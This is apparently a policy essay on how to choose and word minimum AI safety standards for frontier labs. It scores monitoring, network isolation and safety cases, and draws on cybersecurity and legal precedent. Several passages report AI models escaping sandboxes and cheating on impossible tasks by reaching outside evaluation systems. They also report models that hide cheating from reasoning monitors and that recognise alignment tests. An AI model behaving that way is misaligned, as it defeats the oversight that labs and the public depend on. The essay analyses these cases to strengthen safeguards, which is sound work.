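Some of these have a precedent in cybersecurity. *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8*, a checklist from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, lists its design principles. They include choosing measures using data on how attackers behave, making each one practical and measurable, and not adding measures just because they would be good to do. A drafter working from the overlapping lists of AI safeguards could easily add measures for that reason.

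Few practices do well on all six tests, and one of the most useful today can also be one of the least durable. For example, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Durability is also hard to project from a few results. In UK AISI's test of undetected sandbox escapes, the success rate jumped from less than 15% to 45% with Mythos 5.2, but 凤凰网 reports that it was 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, whose developer is undisclosed. That is still more than double the rate before Mythos 5.2, but the results don't show a steady trend that a drafter could extend into next year.

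Repetition and durability conflict because repeating a result takes time. If three labs need a year to confirm that a technique works, they may replace the models they tested before they finish. The techniques with the longest record are often those that researchers tested on the weakest models.

A practice that is easy to check may do little to reduce risk. An inspector can easily confirm that a lab has written a risk assessment, but the lab can write one without becoming any safer. Evidence that a practice works is harder to get, and companies don't always plan to collect it. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's then-current framework at 10% for evidence that its safeguards against misalignment would be sufficient. They suggested testing such safeguards on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

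### What experts agree on

The quickest way to choose a baseline is to ask experts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked people from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what labs should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits.

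Lab staff agreed more strongly on average than academics or people from civil society, which is encouraging if one expects companies to resist. But the statements were easy to agree with. One of the most popular, that labs should implement "state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques", didn't specify any techniques. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement if they answered all 50.

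The ranking also looks different after the incidents of 2026. Containing models with dangerous capabilities came 33rd of the 50 practices, and treating internal deployment like external deployment came 45th, though both had more support than opposition. None of the survey's statements covered reading a model's reasoning, because the survey took place two years before *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued for it.

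*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey that addressed effectiveness more directly. In it, 76 experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and public health risks, and harmful bias. Incident reporting was rated highest, with 70–91% of the experts agreeing that it would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. The figures were 70–86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62–87% for third-party audits.

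These 76 respondents were a quarter of the 303 people approached, and only about six worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also asked them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly, and that a capable regulator was checking. Those assumptions are a reasonable way to isolate a measure's value, but anyone setting a standard has to worry about whether they would hold. None of the four risks was a model acting against its developers' intentions, so the survey gives little guidance on control techniques.

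At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. One of the measures was unlearning, which later turned out to be easy to reverse. The experts may have meant only that labs could attempt it, but their confidence was little help in foreseeing the problem.

Expert agreement can show that a practice is worth considering and that few informed people object to it, but not how well the practice works, in which form, or on which models. Experts may also agree because they have read the same papers.

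### Common practice and the tugboat case

A standard-setter could instead require whatever most labs already do. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether someone was negligent, and a US appeals court answered it in a case about tugboats.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal up the east coast when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost its last barge. A radio forecast had predicted stronger winds in time for the tugs to take shelter, but neither received it. The only radio receivers aboard were the masters' own, and they weren't working.

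In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers, even though receivers were not yet customary and only one company supplied them to its tugs. Hand wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must in the end decide what care requires.

Hand still gave custom some weight because he accepted that reasonable care is usually what people ordinarily do. But a receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave warnings that crews could get no other way. The court also had unusually good evidence that forecasts affected what masters did. Masters of other tows who had heard an earlier, milder forecast had taken shelter, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have done so if he had received the later one.

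A standard-setter can apply the same reasoning to labs. If one lab has shown that a precaution is practical and useful, other labs can't easily justify omitting it by saying that few labs use it. The comparison is strongest for cheap precautions, such as keeping records where agents can't change them. It is weaker for live monitoring, which, like the radio, gives warnings that may not be available from other sources, but adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

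Hand was also judging a loss that had already happened, and witnesses could say what a warning would have changed. Courts that look back in this way may give too little weight to the burden a precaution puts on everyone else. A later decision cites both Hand and a 1974 Washington State case in which the court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a routine glaucoma test to patients under 40, although their profession didn't require it. Such a court has the undiagnosed patient in front of it and may overlook the healthy people who would get false alarms.

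Choosing the baseline by common practice can also give existing safeguards too much credit. Most frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but wide adoption doesn't show that these thresholds reduce harm.

### Choosing from incidents

Cybersecurity agencies have more to go on because they can study many real attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2017), the government's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, published a baseline called the Essential Eight:

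- updating applications
- updating operating systems
- requiring more than a password to log in
- restricting administrators' privileges
- allowing only approved programs to run
- restricting macros (small programs inside office documents)
- turning off risky features in applications
- making regular backups

The Australian Signals Directorate chose these eight measures based on its experience of responding to incidents, looking for weaknesses, and staging attacks on government organisations to test their defences. Its *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* rates them and many other measures for effectiveness, likely resistance from users, upfront cost and maintenance cost. All eight have the top effectiveness rating, "essential", including updating applications, which is expensive to set up and maintain. Some measures with low upfront and maintenance costs didn't make the list.

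Continuous detection of incidents, probably the closest match to live monitoring, is rated just below "essential" and has very high costs. The ratings also change as attacks change. Multi-factor authentication moved up to "essential" because attackers were stealing so many passwords.

The Essential Eight was a response mainly to outside intruders and ransomware. For an insider who steals data, the agency recommends starting with controls on removable storage and outgoing messages, neither of which is on the list. An AI agent already working on a lab's computers is more like an insider than an outside intruder. A baseline chosen from incidents of customer misuse could therefore be a poor defence against a misbehaving model.

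The Center for Internet Security instead began by having experts sort its safeguards into three groups by cost and difficulty. It then checked the cheapest and easiest group against data on attacks, according to *CIS Introduces v2.0 of the CIS Community Defense Model*. An earlier edition, the *CIS Community Defense Model v1.0 for CIS Controls v7.1*, describes the method. Analysts used a large annual report on data breaches and other sources to identify five important types of attack, broke each type down into the techniques attackers use, and matched those techniques with safeguards.

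The Center for Internet Security (2021) found that the cheapest group of safeguards on its checklist defended against 77% of the attack techniques in a catalogue, and the full set of 153 defended against 91%. By type of attack, the cheapest group's coverage ranged from 77% for malware to 86% for web application attacks and insider misuse. These results support starting with a small set of safeguards. However, the percentages measure how many catalogued techniques the safeguards defend against, not how many attacks they prevent, and the organisation was assessing its own checklist.

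AI has much less data. The best-documented containment failures of 2026 number only a handful and come mostly from OpenAI and UK AISI, which published detailed accounts. A lab that doesn't disclose its incidents adds nothing to the evidence. If a measure would have stopped three of four known incidents, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. If it would have stopped 300 of 400, the range would be about 71% to 79%. Even the larger sample could mislead if the next generation of models failed in new ways.

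Near-misses could supply more cases. UK AISI describes a hacking evaluation that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage, but impossible tasks also contributed to the more serious incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI. A few cases that share a cause can justify an easy precaution, such as checking that each task has a legitimate solution, even if there are too few to measure how much the precaution helps.

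### Grading the evidence

People who write medical guidelines rank evidence by how likely it is to mislead. Randomised trials, especially several that agree, usually rank highest. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't, come next. Individual case reports rank lower, and expert opinion ranks at or near the bottom. GRADE, a widely used rating system, also marks evidence down if the studies have flaws, disagree with each other, include too few people, measure something other than the outcome that matters, or may leave out unfavourable results.

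On such a scale, the incidents would count as case reports and the two surveys as expert opinion. The study that found a thirtyfold fall in covert behaviour after training would start higher, since it compared the same models before and after. It would then be marked down because it covered only two models from one lab and the models often recognised the tests. The trials of misuse classifiers would rate better, since they measured the attacks the classifiers were meant to stop.

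AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same model on the same task a thousand times with a safeguard and a thousand times without it. They can also show two monitors the same sessions but include the model's reasoning for only one monitor.

Rare violations in real work are harder to study. Suppose a lab runs a million sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious violation, and a new safeguard would halve that number. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lab would need about 4.7 million sessions with the safeguard and as many without it. The trial would take nine or ten days, and the sessions without the safeguard would contain about 47 serious violations. The lab would also need some other way to find every violation. Few people would want it to run this trial on agents with access to important systems, so most of the evidence will have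 to come from planted violations and simulations.

Industries such as nuclear power also rank the safeguards themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a hierarchy that puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. The paper attempts an ordering for AI that starts with safeguards in the data and the model and moves outwards to the surrounding system. This order is debatable. Removing an internet connection changes only the surrounding system, but it is closer to what a nuclear engineer would call inherently safe than training a model to behave well, which changes the model's design in a way that nobody can yet confirm holds in every situation.

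Any grading depends on outsiders being able to examine the studies. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers who publish image-recognition results usually share the code, the model and a fixed test, but a company that reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons may publish neither the test procedure nor the threshold for what counts as dangerous.

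They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require researchers to list every such safety claim in a paper. For each claim, the researchers would say which version of the model they tested, in what setting, and how uncertain the result is. They would publish the supporting material or, if that was too dangerous, show it to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, they could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or that its safeguards were adequate.

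A standard-setter could borrow this rule and refuse to count evidence that no outsider has examined. That would exclude a lot of evidence, including OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in sandbox compromises, which would need an outside check before it counted. The conference's own rule would cover only some of the labs' claims, because labs publish many of them in system cards and blog posts, and the pilot of confidential review would cover at most five papers a cycle. A reproducible result may also have little to do with real use, so a standard-setter would require reproducibility before grading a study but would still need to grade it.

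### Why safeguards need scoring together

All four approaches tend to assess practices one at a time, but a baseline is a set of practices, and its value depends on whether those practices fail in the same cases.

Suppose a lab has three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same actions, 100 in 1,000 get through, because the second and third safeguards catch nothing that the first one misses.

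Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly increase the share of harmful actions that get past all of them. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. If 1% defeat all three for some shared reason and the remaining failures are independent, about 1.1% get through, roughly 11 times as many. If the shared part is 5%, just over 5% get through.

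*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

Dung and Mai examine seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all to the same degree. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other control techniques, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from alignment techniques.

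Overlap with an existing safeguard's failures can reverse the ranking of two practices. Suppose a lab's existing safeguard misses 10% of harmful actions, and the lab can add either a second safeguard that misses 5% or one that misses 20%. If the existing safeguard also misses everything in that 5%, adding the first option leaves 5% of harmful actions uncaught. If the safeguard that misses 20% fails independently of the existing one, adding it leaves only 2% uncaught.

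In a survey, Uuk and colleagues asked experts to choose the best ten measures as a set. Bans on high-stakes uses ranked higher in these sets than when experts rated each measure separately, while giving outside researchers access to models ranked lower. The experts may have been considering which measures complement each other.

There is almost no data on how often AI safeguards fail together. In OpenAI's September incident, the network controls and the automatic shutdown both failed. If each failed independently 10% of the time, that would happen 1 time in 100, but a single incident isn't enough to establish that the failures had a common cause. Labs could learn more by recording which safeguards caught each planted violation and which missed it, since how often safeguards fail together can't be worked out from a separate average for each one.

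### A scored example

The table scores four practices on the six tests. A score of 2 means the evidence is favourable, 1 means it is mixed or incomplete, and 0 means it is unfavourable. (J) marks a score that is a judgement because no measurement settles it. "Not training on the reasoning" means a lab neither rewards nor penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought.

| Test | Live chain-of-thought monitoring | Not training on the reasoning | Network isolation | Pre-release alignment tests |
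|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 (J) |
| Repetition across labs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 2 (J) | 1 (J) | 2 (J) |
| Side effects | 1 (J) | 1 | 1 (J) | 1 (J) |
| Durability | 0 | 1 (J) | 1 (J) | 0 |
| Checkability | 2 | 0 (J) | 2 | 1 (J) |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Monitoring gets a 2 for effect because several experiments found that access to a model's reasoning helps monitors, though its recall in real use is unknown. It gets a 0 for durability because Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening. Alignment tests also get a 0 for durability because models often recognise them.

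The main evidence that labs should avoid training on a model's reasoning is OpenAI's study, in which a model trained that way kept cheating but stopped saying so. Labs give up little by avoiding it, though nobody has measured how much. The score of 0 for checkability is harsh but seems fair for now, because an outsider would need to inspect the reward systems closely, and METR had to rely partly on the companies' own statements.

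Network isolation gets only a 1 for effect. The incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI show what can happen when agents reach the internet, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often isolation prevents harm. OpenAI has said its security work came at great cost but gave no figure, so the cost score is a judgement.

Eleven of the 24 scores are judgements. If each of those could be one point too high or too low, the totals could range from 7 to 9 for monitoring, 4 to 8 for not training on the reasoning, 5 to 11 for isolation, and 3 to 10 for alignment tests, so any of the four could come first. All four also get a 1 for side effects, so that test doesn't separate them on such a coarse scale.

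The choice of baseline also depends on how the scores are combined. Monitoring and isolation tie on total score, but only isolation would qualify if a 0 on any test ruled a practice out. That rule would be too strict, because a low score can also show what a requirement needs to include. For example, a monitoring requirement could make up for poor durability by calling for a new test for each model.

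Scoring the practices separately creates a bigger problem, because monitoring depends on not training on the reasoning. That practice comes last, so a drafter who wanted only three would drop it. A lab that penalised suspicious reasoning in training could then keep its monitor running but catch less and less misbehaviour. Scoring the two practices as a pair would make more sense.

Monitoring and alignment tests also share a weakness, because a model that realises it is being observed may behave better in a test and write less in its reasoning. Isolation doesn't have this weakness, so combining it with either of them probably helps more than combining the two with each other, though the totals don't show this.

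### Weighing the two errors

Standard-setters will make mistakes whichever method they use. They may require a practice that does nothing, or leave out one that would have prevented serious harm.

An invented example shows how to compare a practice's cost with its expected benefit. Suppose a practice would cost ten labs $20 million a year each, or $200 million in total. If it works, it lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion incident from 2% to 1%, which saves $500 million a year on average. Requiring the practice is worthwhile if it has at least a 40% chance of working. For a $500 billion incident, a 4% chance would be enough.

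A large possible harm doesn't by itself justify requiring almost any practice, because a useless practice can give labs false confidence. Suppose that if the practice doesn't work, labs relax their other safeguards because they trust it, and the yearly chance of an incident rises from 2% to 2.2%. The required chance that the practice works then rises from 40% to 50% for the smaller incident, and from 4% to 20% for the larger one. False confidence matters more when the possible harm is larger because it increases the chance of the incident that the standard is supposed to prevent.

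A practice can qualify for the baseline on fairly weak evidence if it is cheap and unlikely to make a lab careless. Records that agents can't alter are an example, even if nobody ever needs them. Alignment tests need stronger evidence before a standard treats a pass as a reason to release a model, because a lab may act on a misleading result. A standard could still require labs to run the tests and report the results, without letting them relax other safeguards when a model passes.

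The two errors also differ in who notices them. Labs see what a useless requirement costs them and will complain about it. If a standard leaves out a useful practice, nobody may notice until an incident, and even then investigators have to work out whether the practice would have helped. A standard-setter that listens mainly to complaints will therefore tend to require too little. After a serious incident, it may require too much, adding every measure that might have prevented that failure. Those measures could be hard to remove later, because an official who drops a safeguard risks being blamed for the next incident. If each requirement whose evidence is still weak had an expiry date, someone would have to justify keeping it.

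## Should a standard name techniques or the results they must achieve?

After choosing a practice for the baseline, standard-setters must decide how to word the requirement. They can name the practice, set a result that each lab may reach in its own way, or require each lab to argue that its system is safe enough. The wording can determine whether a lab passes.

### The same requirement in three forms

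Take the oversight of agents during training, where an unnoticed violation can earn a reward and so become more common. A rule that names the technique might read:

> While a model trains with access to tools, a separate monitor must read its chain of thought and its actions. If staff do not clear an alert within 30 minutes, the run must pause.

A rule that sets a measured result doesn't mention a monitor:

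> While a model trains with access to tools, the lab must stop at least 90% of serious violations within an hour and interrupt no more than 1% of harmless sessions. An outside tester measures both rates with planted violations before the run begins and monthly until it ends.

A duty to present a safety case leaves out the pass mark as well:

> Before starting a training run in which a model uses tools, the lab must present a written argument, supported by evidence, that the run is safe enough. The run may start only if an independent reviewer accepts the argument.

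Suppose three labs apply. Lab A uses a weak monitor to read all of its model's reasoning and stops only 60% of planted violations. Lab B trains a looped model that produces little written reasoning, but it stops 95% using detectors on the model's internal activity. Lab C has no monitor and trains its model in an offline sandbox that outside testers have failed to break.

| Lab | Named technique | Measured result | Safety case |
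|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak monitor | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| B: good detectors, little written reasoning | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether the reviewer trusts the detectors |
| C: strong sandbox, no monitor | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether the reviewer thinks the sandbox is enough |

Lab A passes and Lab B fails under a standard that names a technique, although Lab B stops far more violations. A standard that requires a measured result corrects this but doesn't count Lab C's sandbox. Only a standard based on a safety case lets a lab count all its safeguards together. A careful reviewer might still reject Lab C's case, because a sandbox doesn't prevent a model from earning rewards for cheating inside it.

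### What each design offers

A lab can adopt a named technique quickly by copying a competitor, and an inspector can soon see whether it has. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, compared specific rules with safety cases as ways for a regulator to judge compliance. They note that rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to scrutinise, that inspectors can apply them consistently, and that following them often costs developers less. But the regulator, which has less information and expertise than the developers, has to know which practices are adequate, and the developers have no incentive to do more than the rule requires.

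A standard that requires a measured result lets the lab choose its method, so Lab B can keep its detectors and improve them. The standard then depends on the measurement, which is hard to make during training because a tester who got the model to misbehave in the real run might train it to misbehave. The tester therefore has to plant the violations in copies of training sessions, where the rewards aren't used to train the model. The copies must be realistic enough for the result to apply to the real run.

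*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system.

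A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a training run, the objective might be to keep the chance that an agent reaches anyone else's systems below 1 in 1,000. The argument would break this down into smaller claims, for example that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that the lab would notice an agent looking for one, and that staff could halt the run in time. The evidence would be test results and records that support each claim. The scope would list the model, its tools, its sandbox and the changes that would require a new case. The reviewer assumes the run is unsafe until the lab shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the lab.

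Some objectives are too strict to test directly. Buhl and colleagues give the example of requiring that a released model have a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing this with 95% confidence from its operating record alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the lab has to argue from other evidence.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, but this no longer works for a model that may have critical hacking skills, such as Astra. The lab then has to argue that its safeguards would prevent that harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting this kind of argument. Researchers have since tested monitors and sandboxes much more, but they still have little evidence about how these safeguards perform in real use.

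Buhl and colleagues nevertheless concluded that safety cases suit the highest-risk frontier systems. The technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and the few companies involved can probably afford the work. Labs have also shown interest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines how a safety case can combine safeguards inside a model with safeguards around it. OpenAI made safety cases its long-term aim in September, but acknowledged that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

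The case for flexibility is weaker for security practices than for training methods. A rule can name a security practice exactly, such as removing a network connection, but nobody knows which training method will make the next model honest.

### How each design can fail

A lab can adopt a technique the standard names and still get little from it, as Lab A does. It might run the monitor with outdated instructions or send the alerts to people who are too busy to read them. Requiring a performance test as well helps, but the standard then also has to deal with the problems of measuring performance. For a few practices, such as keeping records out of the agents' reach, checking that the lab has adopted them is nearly enough.

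If a standard requires a measured result, labs have an incentive to prepare for the test. Suppose a lab's monitor catches 95% of violations of the kinds testers usually plant and 50% of all others. It would pass a test with a 90% pass mark, but if a fifth of real violations are of other kinds, it would catch only 86% of real violations overall.

A lab can also pass by retaking the test. A monitor that truly catches 85% of violations has about a 2.5% chance of catching at least 180 of 200 planted ones. If the lab tests ten slightly different versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The tester can guard against both problems by using new cases each time, keeping them secret and publishing the result of every attempt.

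Rules that name techniques can also keep labs using outdated methods, as a requirement to read a model's reasoning would if models stopped reasoning in text. A rule that requires a measured result should last longer, but the planted cases used to measure it also go out of date, because they reflect the misbehaviour people knew about when they wrote them. Keeping the cases outside the text of the rule lets the tester replace them without waiting for an amendment.

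The main danger with a safety case is that a lab writes it to persuade. Its staff want the run to go ahead, they know the system better than the reviewer does, and they choose what to include. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also criticise a published framework for AI safety cases that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the results to the claim. A reviewer would have to guess why passing those tests ruled out every such attack.

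Much therefore depends on how many unsound safety cases the reviewer catches. Suppose a fifth of the cases that labs submit are unsound, and the reviewer accepts all the sound ones. About 11% of the accepted cases are unsound if the reviewer misses half of the unsound ones, and about 2% if the reviewer misses a tenth. There is little direct evidence of how well safety cases work even in older industries, though Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

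Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, starting before development and continuing until the system is retired. They accept that much of the work on AI safety cases falls short of this because it concentrates on the decision to deploy. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one part of the argument. Similarly, they would want managers to consider the danger of an AI model with less readable reasoning before anyone builds it.

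This reply answers Greenblatt only if labs start writing their cases early. A lab that starts when the model is finished will tend to use the case to defend decisions it can no longer easily reverse. An inspector could check the dates on the drafts and whether the lab ever changed its plans because of the argument.

Another way to counter a persuasive case is to have someone write a risk case, which argues that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's written dissent is similar. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and because authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But a short dissent takes much less work than a full rival case, so their objection doesn't seem decisive.

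### Combining the designs

A standard can name a default technique and let a lab replace it with something at least as good. For oversight during training, the clause might read:

> A separate monitor must read the model's chain of thought and its actions. A lab may use another method if an outside tester finds that, on the same planted cases, it stops at least as many violations as the monitor and raises no more false alarms.

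A smaller lab could adopt the default without proving that monitoring works, and Lab B could apply to use its detectors. European rail rules offer a similar choice. According to Buhl and colleagues, they allow three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: following guidelines, comparing the system with another one, or estimating the risk directly. Safety cases for self-driving cars often aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

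Showing that two methods are equally good takes a lot of testing. If the default and the substitute each catch 90% of 200 separate planted violations, the substitute could still be about six percentage points worse. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 1,700 violations for each method, though testing both on the same cases, as the clause requires, usually lowers the number. The tester should also check which violations each method misses and whether investigators can tell afterwards what the agent was trying to do. Written reasoning often helps them work this out, while a detector's alarm may explain very little.

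Requirements can also tighten as models become more capable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a tracked area needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. METR's template for companies behind the frontier requires more measures at each successive capability threshold. For training, a standard might require only reliable records when a model can't run code, add the default monitor once it can run code, and add a safety case once it can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. Labs would then do the most expensive work only for their most dangerous models.

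The top tier can delay training. eWeek reported that in August, when Astra appeared to be approaching the "Critical" level, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards.

Tiers work only if someone notices in time that a model has crossed into the next one. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises one of the company's "Critical" thresholds, which is met only when progress between generations of models becomes five times as fast and stays that fast for several months. The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold applied. OpenAI also decides itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and it doesn't define a generational improvement precisely enough for anyone to measure. The post proposes instead that development halt when a model can complete,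 half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That threshold is much easier to check, though testers would need a supply of two-month tasks.

Scheduled review keeps both the rules and the safety cases up to date. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could expire after a set time, such as two years. Two years now looks far too long for any argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning. They also suggest that events such as a new jailbreak could require an earlier update. In one of their examples, a lab must prepare a new case after further training that uses more than 10% of the pretraining compute.

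Researchers disagree about whether safety cases should eventually become rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to discover good practices, then turn those practices into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a related proposal in another paper, saying that turning arguments into hard standards removes the flexibility that justified using safety cases.

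A standard can combine the two approaches to some extent by making a proven technique the default while still requiring each lab to explain why its whole set of safeguards is enough for its own model. For example, offline training could become a default if several labs' safety cases show that it works well.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a design of this kind for all frontier labs. Labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Under the proposal, the test for the first threshold should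 focus on monitorability. This is a sensible place to start because overseers who can't tell what a model is doing will struggle to show that their other safeguards work.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity alongside other evaluations, an idea from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which also published the company's scores. A lab can measure perplexity on a base model before reinforcement learning begins, so the result could trigger a check at a useful moment.

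Perplexity would work badly as the sole basis for a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that scores are hard to compare between labs because training data and the way models divide text into tokens differ. It also finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Reasoning models appeared in between, so a limit on perplexity would have missed one of the largest changes in how AI works.

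Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports them in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that the measure misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability measure and GPT-4.5 scored 137, yet GPT-4.5 did better on perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

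Labs could also easily train to the test, by changing their training so that the score looks worse while the model stays as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

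OpenAI left others to settle the details that would make its proposal enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that it gives no timetable. Neither account mentions how monitorable a model would have to be. Stephen Downes (2026), a writer on learning technology, called the principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

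That is fair for now, since a limit that loosens whenever labs feel more confident would restrict very little. It would be less fair if labs fixed the test in advance. An invented first step could be quite modest:

> Before a lab begins reinforcement learning on a new base model, an outside tester must find that the lab's monitoring catches at least 90% of planted violations by its most capable existing model.

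This version doesn't compare perplexity between labs, and a lab can't avoid it by making a score look worse. But it tests the previous model, and the next one could be much harder to monitor, so the tester would have to repeat the test as training progressed.

### Would a minimum standard claim too much?

All these designs assume that someone can tell when safeguards are adequate. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that anyone currently can. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but they write only for themselves.

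A review of frameworks that five companies published between December 2023 and March 2025 compares developing frontier AI with crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on those they still can't detect. Most of the frameworks included measures against known dangers, some included efforts to find new ones, and hardly any allowed for dangers that nobody had identified. None stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place.

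Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks treat test results as facts. Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" severe risks when it could only mean models it had assessed as posing them. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Collman and colleagues want labs to estimate the total risk, including the chance that a test has missed a dangerous ability, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefit.

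Partial coverage can offer very little protection against a capable opponent. Suppose a sandbox has 100 possible ways out and the lab has closed 99. An agent that picks one at random gets out 1% of the time, but one that tries them all will get out unless someone stops it first.

The companies have since replaced or revised most of these frameworks, and Anthropic's August risk report at least estimated, in words rather than numbers, how well its safeguards would work. But the objection also applies to a minimum standard. A list of required practices mostly addresses known dangers, and official approval could make people trust it more than they would trust a company's own promises.

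Careful drafting can reduce the problem. The standard can require labs to record near-misses, much as the petroleum industry investigates them to find and document unknown risks. It can favour safeguards that don't depend on predicting what a model will try, such as removing a network connection. It can also require each lab to publish its estimate of the remaining risk. The estimate may be little better than a guess, but Collman and colleagues argue that outsiders can at least criticise a written guess.

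The standard should also treat its requirements as the minimum every lab must meet, not as proof that a lab can safely go ahead. A rule that names a technique requires only that, for example, a certain monitor be running. In a safety case, the lab claims that the run itself is safe, so false confidence matters most there. But a safety case is also the only one of the three designs in which a reviewer can refuse a run because nobody knows enough to justify it.

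Collman and colleagues would probably expect an honest reviewer to refuse often. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence at the current level of understanding. If they are right, no set of monitors and sandboxes makes building it acceptable, and a minimum standard would be useful mainly for the less capable models that labs train before superintelligence.

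## Who could write such a standard, and what do current laws require?

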